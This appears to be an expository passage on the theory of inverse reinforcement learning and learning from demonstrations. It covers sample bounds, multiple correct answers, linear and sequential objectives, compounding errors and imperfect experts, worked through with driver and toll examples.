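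2^M ≤ |R|, or M ≤ log₂|R|.

For the 1,001 rewards, this bound allows at most nine errors, but the learner makes at most two. After an error in the first context, the true reward has weight 2, and in the second context the two answers tie with support of 998 each. If the learner breaks the tie wrongly, the true reward's weight rises to 4, and answer 1 wins every later vote.

In one variant, the learner may offer k answers and needs only one to be correct, like a navigation app that suggests several routes. The learner picks the answers one at a time, each time counting only the rewards that its earlier picks haven't satisfied, and multiplies weights by k + 1 instead of 2. It makes at most log_{k+1}|R| errors, so at most four with three answers and 1,001 rewards.

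For random contexts, the learner again picks one of its T successive rules at random, but now makes a new pick for each new context. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its loss of value is at most of order (log|R| + log(1/δ))/T. This holds however the expert chooses among the correct answers, even if the choice depends on earlier rounds. But the learner has to store a weight for every reward, and there may be no single reward under which its answers in different contexts are all optimal. It is an open question whether a deterministic learner, or one that always follows some reward in the class, could need as few demonstrations.

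### One question against any number of demonstrations

A bound in terms of log|R| gives no guarantee for infinite classes. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) determines which infinite classes can be learned from demonstrations when each context has at most ℓ correct answers. It also compares demonstrations with two more informative kinds of feedback. In one, the learner sees the full set of correct answers. In the other, it proposes an answer and is told whether it is correct.

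The main example has three possible answers and infinitely many contexts. Under most candidate objectives, two answers are correct in each context: answer 1 and either 2 or 3, where the choice between 2 and 3 can vary across contexts in any pattern. Under one exceptional candidate, 2 and 3 are correct in every context and 1 never is.

A learner who sees the full set of correct answers once knows whether the expert has one of the patterned objectives or the exceptional one. From then on it can avoid errors by always answering 1 if the objective is patterned, or always answering 2 if it is exceptional. Asking once whether 1 is correct works equally well. But if the learner sees only the answers the expert chooses, and an expert with a patterned objective never chooses 1, the record contains only 2s and 3s, which an expert with the exceptional objective could also have produced.

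No number of such demonstrations helps. Suppose the exceptional candidate is the true one with probability one third, and otherwise coin tosses determine the pattern. In a new context, answer 1 is wrong with probability one third. Answer 2 is wrong if the objective is a patterned one (probability two thirds) and the pattern has a 3 there (probability one half), so it is also wrong with probability one third. The same holds for answer 3. Every learner therefore errs on a new context with probability one third. This is consistent with the bound of Joshi and colleagues, which allows about one error per context because N contexts give 2^N + 1 candidates.

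Under the *intersection* of several objectives, an answer is correct in a given context only if it is correct under all of them. The intersection is undefined in contexts where no answer meets this condition. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in general, a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its members are learnable from full answer sets. In the example, intersecting a patterned candidate with the exceptional one leaves a single correct answer, 2 or 3, in an arbitrary pattern that cannot be learned from a sample.

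Intersections matter because, if the expert shows only answers that several objectives share, the record fits all of them. A learner that succeeds whichever objective is true therefore has to give shared answers nearly all the time. The converse is harder to prove and uses the fact that if a group of objectives has no shared answer in some context, then some subgroup of at most ℓ + 1 of them has none either. One such subgroup consists of any one objective in the group, which accepts at most ℓ answers, and, for each of those answers, an objective that rejects it. The scenario bound uses Helly's theorem in the same way for convex sets.

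### Why small errors can take so many demonstrations

When the class is learnable and the list of possible answers is finite, Hanneke and colleagues' learner needs on the order of d/ε^ℓ demonstrations, up to logarithms. Here d is a version of the VC dimension for the class of intersections. When each demonstration shows the full set of optimal answers, the order is only d/ε, with d measured on the original class.

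The exponent comes from how conflicts relate to errors. The learner keeps a collection of candidates, including the true one, in which any ℓ + 1 members rarely lack an answer they all accept. In a given context, let ν be the probability that a randomly drawn candidate rejects the most widely accepted answer. If ℓ + 1 candidates are drawn independently, the first accepts at most ℓ answers. Each of these answers can be matched with a different one of the other ℓ candidates, which rejects it with probability at least ν. So with probability at least ν^ℓ, the ℓ + 1 candidates have no answer they all accept.

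So if conflicts occur in a fraction η of contexts, the average error can be as high as η^(1/ℓ). A minimax argument then gives a single randomised rule that works against every candidate in the collection. To bring the error down to 5 per cent, the learner has to make conflicts rarer than 1 in 400 when ℓ is 2, and rarer than 1 in 8,000 when ℓ is 3. Establishing that conflicts are this rare takes a correspondingly large sample.

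For some classes this penalty is unavoidable. In the version with ℓ = 2, the contexts are the squares of an n-by-n board with one hidden column and one hidden row. For each square, a coin toss picks answer 1 or 2, which is then correct there. The other answer is also correct, except that answer 1 is wrong in the hidden column where the coin picked 2, and answer 2 is wrong in the hidden row where the coin picked 1. The expert always gives the answer the coin picked, so the demonstrations contain no information about the hidden column or row.

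On a square the learner hasn't seen, whichever answer it gives is wrong with probability 1/(2n), and there are n² squares. On a board of side 10, about half the squares are still unseen after 70 demonstrations, so the average error is at least about 2.5 per cent. On a board of side 100, seeing half the squares takes 7,000 demonstrations, a hundred times as many, and the average error is then at least about 0.25 per cent, a tenth of the earlier figure. If each example showed every optimal answer, a few times n examples would usually reveal both hidden lines, since an answer is missing on about half of their squares. The learner could then avoid nearly all errors.

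This is a worst case, and Hanneke and colleagues note that other classes with the same dimension need only on the order of 1/ε demonstrations.

The theory also requires a fixed limit ℓ. Learning may still be possible when the sets of correct answers are finite but can be arbitrarily large. However, Hanneke and colleagues prove that in this setting, no quantity that depends only on a class's finite subclasses, as the VC dimension does, is finite for exactly the learnable classes.

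Guessing works well when most answers are correct. Suppose the contexts come in groups, where the j-th group has j + 2 possible answers and all but one are correct in each context. If the wrong answer can vary freely, no learner can work out which it is in new contexts, but a random guess errs with probability only 1/(j + 2). If we take only finitely many candidates from each group, the combined class is learnable, because the learner can guess in the later groups and has only finitely many candidates to consider in the earlier ones. But these finite sets of candidates can grow in complexity without bound from group to group, so a quantity computed from them would be infinite.

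### When an adversary chooses the contexts

Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, extend the error bound of Joshi and colleagues to infinite classes, with an adversary choosing the contexts. For each kind of feedback, they define a dimension that equals the smallest number of errors a deterministic learner can guarantee. When the learner sees only one correct answer per round, the dimension must count errors over the whole game. The learner is never told when it errs, so the adversary can wait until the end to decide which remaining candidate was the true one.

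In another setting, the learner sees one correct answer and is also told whether its own answer was correct. In the example with three answers, the learner can then answer 1 until that is wrong and 2 from then on, so it makes at most one error. Without the extra feedback, an adversary who keeps presenting new contexts can make the learner err in at least a third of the rounds.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, start with candidates that each pick one action, and several candidates may be acceptable at once. For instance, a driver might be happy with either the fastest route or the cheapest. Seeing the driver take the fastest route doesn't rule out the cheapest, so no observation eliminates an individual candidate. Shao and colleagues therefore keep track of *sets* of candidates. If the two routes differ, the same observation eliminates the set that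 contains only "cheapest".

Their first bound allows 637 errors for ten candidates, though they call it loose and later replace it with exact dimensions. The reweighting rule can be applied by treating each non-empty set of candidates as one reward, which accepts whatever any member of the set would choose. Ten candidates form 1,023 such sets, so the rule makes at most nine errors.

In both papers, these guarantees fail if the true sets of correct answers lie outside the class. The learner's regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with only two or three candidates. In an example from Hanneke and colleagues, there is one context, and the candidates accept {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Suppose 1 and 2 are correct two thirds of the time and only 3 is correct otherwise. The expert can then show all three answers equally often, and can do the same if the answers swap roles,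 so the learner cannot tell the three versions apart. In at least one version, any learner errs at least 4/9 of the time, while the best candidate has the wrong set only 1/3 of the time.

### Why linear objectives are easier

None of these hard classes consists of linear objectives. If an action is greedy under both θ₁ and θ₂ in some context, it is also greedy under θ₁ + θ₂, and any action that is not greedy under both scores strictly less under the sum. So wherever two linear objectives share a best action, the intersection of their sets of greedy actions is the set of greedy actions for the linear objective θ₁ + θ₂.

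Intersections therefore add nothing to the class, and Hanneke and colleagues' condition reduces to learnability from full answer sets. The class is learnable in that sense whenever menus have at most K actions, because d weights can produce only polynomially many patterns of greedy actions on a list of contexts. So with linear scores and finite menus, one demonstrated action per context is enough. This argument doesn't apply to the class with three answers because that class isn't closed under addition. Adding the scores of a patterned candidate and the exceptional one gives an objective outside the class, which accepts only the pattern's answer.

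The general theorem still allows a sample size of order 1/ε^ℓ, with ℓ as large as K, but a direct argument gives a smaller bound. Drawing θ at random from the consistency set avoided ties when the expert's best action was unique, and with a small change it also works for an expert who has ties. If the driver takes each bridge at some point when both are on offer, the inequalities force the weight on views to be zero. The consistency set is then flat, so the learner draws θ from a continuous distribution within it.

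Suppose the expert takes a* in a new context s, and let a be any other action. If ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a*) is orthogonal to every vector in the consistency set, then it is orthogonal to θ*, which belongs to the set, so the expert is indifferent between the two actions and a is also correct. Otherwise, a random θ makes the two actions tie with probability zero. So, with probability one, whenever a* is greedy under the learned objective, every other greedy action is correct too.

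The probability of an error is therefore at most the set-level mismatch. The VC argument bounds this mismatch for every consistent objective and does not require a unique best action. It needs only independent demonstrations, so the expert may break ties at random, but the tie-breaking rule must not change over time. The resulting bound has no exponent ℓ and depends on K only logarithmically. Joshi and colleagues leave continuous classes, including linear scores, to future work. For an optimal expert and finite menus, the VC argument gives a rate within logarithmic factors of the best possible, though the constants are as poor as before.

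The two-reward example is harmless in this setting. If each answer has a single feature, equal to 1 for answer 0 and 0 for answer 1, then a positive weight represents the reward that accepts only 0, and a weight of zero represents the reward that accepts both. The demonstrations are consistent with every weight from zero upwards. Only the boundary weight, zero, could lead the learner to answer 1, and a weight drawn at random from this range is positive with probability one, so the learner answers 0.

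The incenter estimator handles ties less well. If a driver uses both bridges, the consistency set has no interior, so the incenter program has no solution. Exact ties can also be very informative. If a driver pays $5 to save ten minutes one day and refuses the same offer the next, and both choices were optimal, the driver values a minute at exactly 50 cents. But a driver who values a minute at 52 cents and made a small mistake on the second day would make the same choices.

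### Value lost and exact correctness

The regret bounds still hold when several actions are optimal, because the inequality behind the cutting-plane game requires only that no action score higher than the expert's under θ*. These bounds include the √d bound on total regret, which holds even for infinite menus. A learner who takes the other bridge incurs no regret, and one who picks the worse of two nearly equal routes incurs very little.

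Measuring lost value does not by itself make learning possible. In the example with three answers, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so regret equals the number of errors. The regret bounds hold because the scores are linear. Linearity rules out the class in that example, and it means an adversary can force further mistakes only if they lose little value.

A bound on regret limits the probability of an error only if every incorrect action loses at least some fixed positive amount Δ, as with the number of mistakes in the online setting. With 10 features and 300 demonstrations, the online bound on expected regret was 0.14. If Δ is 0.5, the probability of an error is at most about 27 per cent. If Δ is 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is useless. No positive Δ exists for a driver whose menus include tolls arbitrarily close to the true value of time.

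The guarantee for the random draw grows with log K, the plain scenario program may tie the expert's action with wrong ones, and the incenter program may have no solution. When the expert has ties, these results therefore don't show whether a learner can always choose correct actions at the rate d/T for menus of any size, including infinite ones.

No single dimension can characterise learnability when answer sets are finite but can be arbitrarily large. Another open question, from Hanneke and colleagues, is whether a family of dimensions, one for each level of accuracy, could do so.

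Even when a learner can always act correctly, seeing one action per context may not show it which other actions would have been acceptable. If a driver always takes the bridge with the view, the recorded trips are the same whether the driver likes the view or takes that bridge out of habit. The learner can safely recommend the bridge in either case, but a planner can't tell from these trips how much drivers would mind if it closed.

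## Whether a bound for single choices holds for decisions over time

A driver who picks one route from a list makes a single choice, while one who decides at every junction makes a series of choices, each of which determines which junctions come next. The PAC bounds assume that contexts are independent draws and that the score is linear in the unknown weights, and both assumptions need checking when the expert acts over time. The bounds also don't cover a learner whose own actions change the contexts it meets later.

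The usual model of decisions over time is a *Markov decision process*. An agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state whose probabilities depend only on s and a. Here the process stops after H steps, where H is the *horizon*. The *value* of a policy in a state is its expected total reward from that state onwards. The *Q-function* Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and it also depends on how many steps remain. An optimal expert always takes an action with the highest Q. Like most of the literature, we assume that r(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩, with d known features φ and unknown weights θ.

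### A whole plan as one action

The earlier bounds need a context, an action and a score. One way to supply them is to treat a complete plan as a single action. The context is then the starting situation, such as a home, a destination and a road map, and the available actions are all the policies the expert could follow from there. Since every reward is linear in θ, so is the value of a policy π:

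value of π from s = ⟨θ, ψ(s,π)⟩,

where ψ(s,π) is the expected sum of the features φ over the H steps. The expert is again maximising a linear score with d weights. If the starting situations are independent draws, the earlier bounds apply to the chance that the expert's plan is not optimal under the learned reward in a fresh starting situation. (Policies that differ only in states they never reach have the same ψ, so we count them as one plan.)

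If each sequence of actions counts as a single action, five options at each of 20 steps make the number of actions K equal to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. For 10 weights and δ = 0.1, the VC argument then requires about 24,000 demonstrations to limit the mismatch to 5 per cent. The scenario bound of Fatemi and colleagues doesn't involve K, so it still requires only about 280. This independence from K is convenient for single choices, but for plans it determines whether the bound is usable.

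For decisions over time, a demonstration is a whole trajectory, so 300 trips of 100 turns each count as 300 demonstrations, not 30,000. The learner also has to know the dynamics, because computing ψ for the plans the expert rejected requires knowing where those plans lead.

Random transitions create a further difficulty. Suppose the bridge takes 10 minutes on nine days in ten and 60 minutes on the other, at random, while the tunnel always takes 20. The bridge averages 15 minutes, so a sensible driver takes it. On a slow day, the learner records a 60-minute trip. If it treats this trip as the chosen action, it gets the inequality 60v ≤ 20v, which no positive value of time satisfies. The driver chose a policy, and the trajectory is only one of its possible outcomes. The exact inequalities hold for ψ(s,π), which the learner can compute from a single trajectory only if the environment is deterministic.

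### One turn at a time

Alternatively, the learner can treat each state as a context and each observed pair of a state and an action as a demonstration. The expert's action is then greedy for the optimal Q-function, so a candidate θ fits a pair (s,a*) when

Q_θ(s,a*) ≥ Q_θ(s,a) for every available action a.

This condition looks like the old one, except that Q_θ is not linear in θ, because it includes the value of acting optimally later, and what is optimal later depends on θ. Each Q_θ(s,a) is a maximum of linear functions of θ, one for each way of continuing. The condition compares two such maxima.

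The three routes from the driver's first morning show what can go wrong. Suppose that at the first junction the driver can turn off onto the 20-minute road, which costs $4, or go straight on to a second junction, where the choice is between the free 30-minute road and the 15-minute road, which costs $9. A camera at the first junction records that the driver went straight on, but nobody records which road the driver took at the second.

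The free road beats the $4 road if v is at most 40 cents a minute, and the $9 road beats it if v is at least a dollar. Going straight on is therefore optimal if

v ≤ 0.4 or v ≥ 1.

If θ₁ is the weight on a minute and θ₂ the weight on a dollar, the positive weights consistent with the observation form two separate cones, θ₁ ≤ 0.4θ₂ and θ₁ ≥ θ₂. Their union is not convex, because values of 30 cents and $1.10 a minute both fit the observation but their average, 70 cents, does not.

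If a second camera had recorded the driver taking the $9 road, only the upper cone would remain. The difficulty arises because the learner doesn't see the continuation. It could guess the continuation and solve a convex problem for each guess, but the number of combinations of guesses can double with every demonstration.

### How badly the scenario argument fails

The proof of the scenario bound relies on Helly's theorem, which holds only for convex sets. Without convexity, the bound can fail completely, even when only one number is unknown.

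Suppose a driver can choose from a long list of roads, numbered from 0, each one minute faster than the one before. The first minute saved costs 1 cent, the second another 2 cents, the third another 3, and so on. A driver who values a minute at between k and k + 1 cents therefore prefers road k to all others. Each morning the driver turns left or right out of the drive. Some of the roads lie to the left and the rest to the right, and the split changes from morning to morning. The learner knows which roads are on each side but sees only which way the driver turns.

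There are N possible mornings, all equally likely. Each subset of the mornings has its own odd-numbered road, which lies to the left on exactly the mornings in that subset. Smaller subsets have lower-numbered roads. The even-numbered roads always lie to the right. The driver's favourite is the road for the full set of mornings, so the driver always turns left.

Another learner always reports the lowest consistent v. After seeing left turns on some set of mornings, it reports the value at which the road for exactly that set becomes the best. No lower value fits, because every road for a different set containing those mornings has a higher number. On every morning the learner has not seen, this road and the even-numbered road that ties with it both lie to the right, so the learner wrongly predicts a right turn.

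With 2T mornings and T demonstrations, the mismatch is at least 50 per cent for every sample. The same rule has an expected mismatch of at most 1/(T + 1) when each demonstration gives a convex constraint. If the learner had seen which road the driver finally took, a single morning would have determined v to within a cent.

As with the polygons, this failure requires a huge number of options. For 600 mornings, there must be more than 2⁶⁰⁰ roads. But planning problems normally have a combinatorial number of continuations, so the size alone doesn't rule out the failure.

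### What the VC argument still gives

The VC argument never used convexity, so it survives. It needs only a limit on the number of patterns of behaviour.

Let P be the number of plans available from a state. Whether an action is greedy depends on how each plan that starts with it compares with each plan that starts with something else. There are at most P²/4 such comparisons, and each checks on which side of a hyperplane through the origin θ lies. Repeating the earlier count with P²/4 in place of K − 1 shows that the VC dimension is at most of order d log P. In a deterministic environment with A actions at each step, P is at most A^H, so the dimension is at most of order

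d · H · log A.

The required sample size now depends on the horizon. For 10 weights, five actions and 20 steps, the bound requires about 42,000 independent state–action pairs for a mismatch of 5 per cent. This number can be much larger when transitions are random, because a plan must then prescribe an action for every state it might reach. In the example of the mornings, about 2^(N+1) roads are enough to label N mornings in every possible way, which shows that some dependence on log P is unavoidable for arbitrary consistent rules.

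A similar contrast between plans and single steps appears when the expert has a taste for randomness, the case Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse in *Fast Rates*. They compare two ways of fitting a reward. One picks the reward that makes the observed actions most likely, step by step. The other minimises the gap between the best value achievable under the reward, including the bonus for randomness, and the total reward of the recorded trajectories. On any one trajectory, the two criteria differ (up to a constant factor) by a sum of terms of the form

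V(s′) − E[V(s′)],

where V is the optimal value under the candidate reward and s′ is the next state. Each term measures luck, meaning how much better the next state turned out than the agent could expect. In a deterministic environment there is no luck and the criteria coincide. In a random one luck averages to zero over unlimited data but not over a finite sample. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it makes the step-by-step criterion non-convex in general, while the whole-trajectory criterion stays convex. The latter also copes with the day of the 60-minute bridge crossing, because it averages over trips and doesn't require each trip to look optimal.

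### Learning the Q-function itself

Another way to keep the score linear is to forget the reward and learn Q directly. Dimanidis, Ok and Mohajerin Esfahani (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization*, do this for controlling machines. Their Q is a cost, so the best control is the one that minimises it:

Q_θ(s,u) = ⟨u, θ_uu u⟩ + 2⟨s, θ_su u⟩,

where s is the state, u the control, and θ_uu and θ_su are matrices of unknown weights. It is quadratic in the control but linear in the weights. The training loss is the amount by which the expert's control exceeds the minimum of Q_θ, and this loss is convex in θ. With 10 state variables and three controls there are 36 weights. If the expert's Q really has this form and the states are independent draws, the scenario bound applies with d = 36, whatever the horizon.

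Their expert is a planning program that is given the future disturbances and computes what the best controls would have been in hindsight. The disturbances are the differences between a system's recorded next states and the predictions of an approximate model of its dynamics. The method then fits Q_θ to the expert's controls, which yields a controller that uses only past information. On simulated robots, Dimanidis and colleagues report results competitive with widely used methods when data are scarce, with far fewer parameters.

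The planner's cost is known from the start. Using the same method to infer an expert's objective would be a problem, because Q is the sum of the immediate cost and future costs, which depend on the dynamics.

Take a car that has drifted x from the centre of its lane. The driver steers by u, and the car's next position is x + bu, where b measures how strongly the car responds. Suppose the driver minimises the square of the steering effort plus the square of the next deviation:

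Q(x,u) = u² + (x + bu)² = (1 + b²)u² + 2b·xu + x².

With b = 1, the weights on u² and xu are both 2, and the best response is u = −x/2. With b = 2, they are 5 and 4, and the best response is u = −0.4x. The driver's aims are the same in both cars, but the Q-functions differ. A learner who uses the first Q-function in the second car chooses u = −x/2, which gives an objective value of 0.25x², compared with the driver's minimum of 0.20x². A learner who had recovered the reward could recompute Q for the new car. The simple bound therefore applies to an objective tied to one set of dynamics, which makes the transfer problems discussed earlier harder still.

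Realizability is also less plausible for Q than for a reward. Dimanidis and colleagues point out that even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, limits on the states or controls make the true Q a piecewise quadratic whose number of pieces can grow exponentially with the planning horizon. A single quadratic is exact only without these limits. Otherwise there may be no θ that fits every demonstration, in which case a bound for consistent estimators does not apply.

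### One mistake can spoil the rest of the trip

Suppose the learner has somehow achieved a low mismatch on single steps. Two problems remain.

The steps of one trajectory are not independent. If an expert waits in the same state for 100 steps, the recording contains 100 copies of one demonstration. The proofs multiply together a factor of 1 − ε for each demonstration, which is valid only if the demonstrations are drawn independently. A learner can avoid this problem by keeping only one randomly chosen step from each trajectory. The bound then holds with T equal to the number of trajectories. Bajgar and colleagues note that most methods in which the learner chooses its queries use isolated states, but that a person teaching a car to drive may find it easier to drive for a while than to annotate many unrelated snapshots.

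The second problem is that the bound covers only states the expert visits. A learner that steers a car slightly wrong ends up near the edge of the road, where the expert never drove and so gave no demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound, so that regret grows with the square of the horizon.

To see where the square comes from, suppose each step can lose at most 1 unit of reward, and let ε be the learner's mismatch at a randomly chosen step of the expert's trajectories. The expected number of mismatches along one of these trajectories is Hε, so the chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point is at most Hε. After departing it can lose at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most

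Hε · H = H²ε.

If ε is instead the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere on the trajectory, the expected loss is at most Hε. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the first bound is 100, which is the largest possible loss, and this one is 1. The table shows three learners to which the 1 per cent applies in different ways. It assumes that a mistake loses the current step and all later ones.

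| Where the 1 per cent occurs | Trips with a mistake | Average loss out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The learner departs from the expert on 1 per cent of trips | 1% | at most 1 |
| Every step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake | 63% | 37 |
| The first step is always wrong and the other 99 are right | 100% | 100 |

The third learner attains the bound H²ε exactly. It would score 99 per cent on a test of single steps.

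The plan-level bounds control the kind of error in the first row. With 10 weights, 999 trajectories and known deterministic dynamics, the scenario bound limits the average mismatch between plans to 1 per cent (provided the estimator avoids ties), so the expected loss is at most 1 out of 100. Errors therefore don't compound in this translation. A learner with only a single-step bound needs ε = 0.0001 to get the same limit on expected loss from H²ε.

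### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to train over several rounds of interaction. The learner starts by executing the expert's policy and gradually shifts to its own, so that it experiences the consequences of its own actions while the expert can still correct them. They proved stronger guarantees for two such algorithms and tested the algorithms on a 3D racing game and Mario Bros.

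The online theory of single choices fits this arrangement well, because it lets an adversary choose each context in response to everything the learner has done. The learner's own drift is a mild adversary by comparison. To measure the damage, we can use the fact that a policy's expected loss over a trip is the expected sum of its gaps

max over a of Q(s,a) − Q(s, learner's action)

in the states the learner itself reaches. Each gap is the regret of a single choice, with Q as the score.

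Suppose that Q is linear in d known features, with weights and features in the unit ball, and that the expert names the right action in every state the learner reaches. The gaps of Gupta and colleagues' learner then add up to less than 13√d over all trips. For d = 10 that is about 41. A single gap can be as large as 2, so the learner can make at most about 20 mistakes of that size, however many trips it takes and however long they are. The assumption about Q is strong, and commenting on every step is a lot of work for the expert, but the bound depends on the horizon only through the scale of Q.

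Bajgar and colleagues start the expert's next demonstration from the state where they expect it to reveal most about the same gaps. In a process with discount factor γ, the total loss stays below ε if the gap is below ε(1 − γ) in every state. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerated loss of 1, the gap must be below 0.01 in each state. This condition covers states the expert rarely visits, so the bound still holds if the learner drifts into them.

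### When the horizon penalty disappears

A short argument shows that a learner with only recordings of the expert can often avoid the H² factor, even if it copies the policy without inferring any reward. The factor had long seemed unavoidable in this setting.

Suppose the expert's deterministic policy is one of M candidates, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with the expert on every step of n recorded trajectories. The earlier argument for a finite list of candidates, applied to whole trajectories, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner departs from the expert on at most a fraction

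ln(M/δ)/n

of trajectories. With M = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, that is just under 1 per cent, and with H = 100 the expected loss is at most 1. The learner saw only the expert's own trajectories, and the loss is still linear in H.

The quadratic bound starts from an average over steps, so it allows for the learner in the third row of the table, which is wrong at the start of every trip. But data from whole trajectories rule out such a learner with the first recording, which it contradicts.

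The horizon can still affect the bound through M, the number of candidate policies. If a policy has a separate rule for each of 100 steps, and each rule comes from a list of 1,000, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰ candidates, and the same guarantee needs about 69,000 trajectories. Using one rule for all steps avoids this. So does using a reward with d weights, since the same weights apply at every step.

According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved the general version for policies fitted by maximum likelihood. If the class contains the expert's policy and is not too rich, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For two deterministic policies, this squared distance is twice the probability that they choose different actions at some point in a trajectory, so it measures the error on whole trajectories.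 Foster and colleagues use it to derive tight bounds on the lost reward.

Comparable bounds took longer to prove for methods that infer a reward, even though these methods can use the dynamics and policy copying can't. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, earlier bounds on their excess risk shrank only as 1/√n and grew quadratically with the horizon H. Their theorem improves the rate to 1/n. The horizon affects this rate only through the size of the features summed over a trajectory, so in favourable cases the rate doesn't depend on H. For example, if the features record a few rare events, a longer trajectory need not have a larger sum.

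This is less reassuring when the learner can't reproduce the expert. Suppose a learner with a poor camera misjudges one junction in a hundred, however much data it has. On most trips with 100 junctions, it will depart from the expert at least once, so a bound on whole-trajectory mismatch is of little use. Its performance then depends largely on whether it can recover, and recordings of an expert who never got lost contain little information about how to do that. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies interactive methods for this case. In these methods, the learner runs its own policy during training, so it practises on states it will meet later. The paper also tests, on continuous control tasks, which states those practice runs should start from.

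### Checking a reward at random states

Scenario programs can also handle decisions over time using random constraints that are not demonstrations. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* for problems where states and actions are continuous quantities, such as positions and forces.

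They write the objective as a cost c(x,a) to minimise, discounted by γ, and first suppose that the learner knows both the dynamics and the expert's whole policy. They then add a second unknown, a function u of the state. The cost c explains the expert if some u satisfies

c(x,a) + γE[u(x′)] − u(x) ≥ 0 for every state x and action a,

with equality, on average, along the expert's own trajectories. The inequalities ensure that u(x) never exceeds the lowest cost achievable from x. The left-hand side is the extra cost of taking a, and the expert never pays any.

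Both conditions are linear in c and u together, so the costs that explain the expert form a convex cone. Using u in place of the value of acting optimally removes the maximum that made Q non-linear. But this works only if the learner knows how the expert continues. In the two-junction example, a learner who saw only the first turn could set u so low at the second junction that every value of time would satisfy the conditions.

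Any behaviour is optimal under a constant cost, including zero, so Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude constant costs by requiring the left-hand side to integrate to 1 over all states and actions. Because there are infinitely many inequalities and possible functions, they build c from n_c given functions and u from n_u others, draw N state–action pairs at random, and impose the inequality only at those pairs. They then find the c and u with the smallest violation. This is a convex scenario program with n_c + n_u + 1 unknowns, so Campi and Garatti's theorem bounds the probability that a fresh random pair violates the inequality by more than this minimum.

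A small probability of violation is enough for single choices, but not for decisions over time. A violation means that the learned cost of some action is too low in some region, and a policy that minimises the learned cost may go to that region and stay there, however small the region is. So Kamoutsi and colleagues require the inequality to hold everywhere, up to an error ε.

They get this from smoothness. If the functions and dynamics change at a limited rate L, a violation larger than ε at one point implies a violation throughout a ball of radius ε/L around it. If such a ball has probability at least g, it is enough to push the probability of violation below g. But in a space with D dimensions, counting states and actions together, the probability of a small ball is of order (ε/L)^D. The number of random pairs therefore grows like

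(L/ε)^D.

With 13 unknowns, 90 per cent confidence and a ratio L/ε of 10, two dimensions need about 3,300 pairs and six dimensions about 33 million, ignoring constants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) had already treated continuous states with unknown dynamics. Kamoutsi and colleagues note that its guarantee has a similar exponential dependence on the dimension of the state space. They suggest drawing the pairs from where the expert goes, but leave the analysis open.

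A second theorem covers a learner who has only the expert's recorded trajectories and a simulator that can produce a next state for any state-action pair. The learner must then estimate the averages in the program, so the number of trajectories grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and also like 1/(1 − γ)². For nine cost functions bounded by 1, two dimensions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence, the formula gives more than 100 million trajectories.

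The guarantee itself is about how good the expert looks under the learned cost. If the conditions hold up to an error ε, the expert's policy is within

ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

of optimal under that cost, which for γ = 0.99 is 101 times ε. This doesn't limit how badly the learner might do under the expert's own cost. Kamoutsi and colleagues also prove that a policy optimal for the learned cost does nearly as well as the expert under at least one cost that explains the expert. But without the normalisation the zero cost is one of those, and under it every policy does equally well, so that result adds little.

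Their experiment has one state variable and one control. Each new state is −1.5 times the previous state plus the control plus noise, and the true cost is the sum of the squares of state and control. They built the learned cost from nine polynomials and u from three, and repeated each run 1,000 times. The probability of a valid cost rose with the number of pairs, as the theorem predicts, but far fewer pairs were enough in practice than the theory requires. When the learner had to estimate the dynamics from the simulator, it needed many more pairs to reach the same confidence.

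## What remains when the expert is not perfectly optimal

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the expert always chooses optimally, and a single suboptimal choice can invalidate them. Real drivers make such choices when they miss exits, misjudge queues or take roads out of habit.

Suppose again that a driver values a minute at 45 cents and that the first two choices left a range of 40 to 60 cents. If the driver then slipped and paid $7 to save ten minutes, the consistency set would be empty, and the learner would at least notice. If the driver pays $5.50 instead, the choice implies v ≥ 0.55, so the consistency set shrinks to the values between 55 and 60 cents, which exclude the true value. The slip looks informative because it cuts the width of the interval from 20 cents to 5. Every consistent estimate now recommends paying 50 cents per minute saved, which the driver would normally refuse.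 Only a toll between 45 and 55 cents per minute saved can expose the slip, and if tolls are spread evenly between nothing and $1 per minute, one trip in ten offers one.

The VC argument applies even when the expert is imperfect, but its bound covers only objectives that fit every demonstration. If every objective in the class disagrees with at least 1 per cent of the driver's choices, a given objective fits 1,000 demonstrations with a probability of at most about 1 in 23,000. As demonstrations accumulate, soon no objective fits them all, so the bound covers none and the scenario program has no solution.

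### Doing nearly as well as the best objective

When the expert is not perfectly optimal, learning theorists set a weaker goal. In *agnostic* learning, the learner tries to predict choices nearly as well as the best objective in the class. If that objective predicts 80 per cent of the driver's choices, the learner aims for slightly less than 80 per cent.

Learning from an imperfect expert takes more data. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate objectives and we want 95 per cent confidence. If one candidate always predicts the expert's choice, 198 demonstrations are enough to ensure that every candidate that fits them all errs at most 5 per cent of the time. If none does, the learner picks the candidate with the fewest mismatches. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to differ from the true one, then implies that about 8,500 demonstrations are enough to bring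 the learner's error rate within 5 percentage points of the best candidate's.

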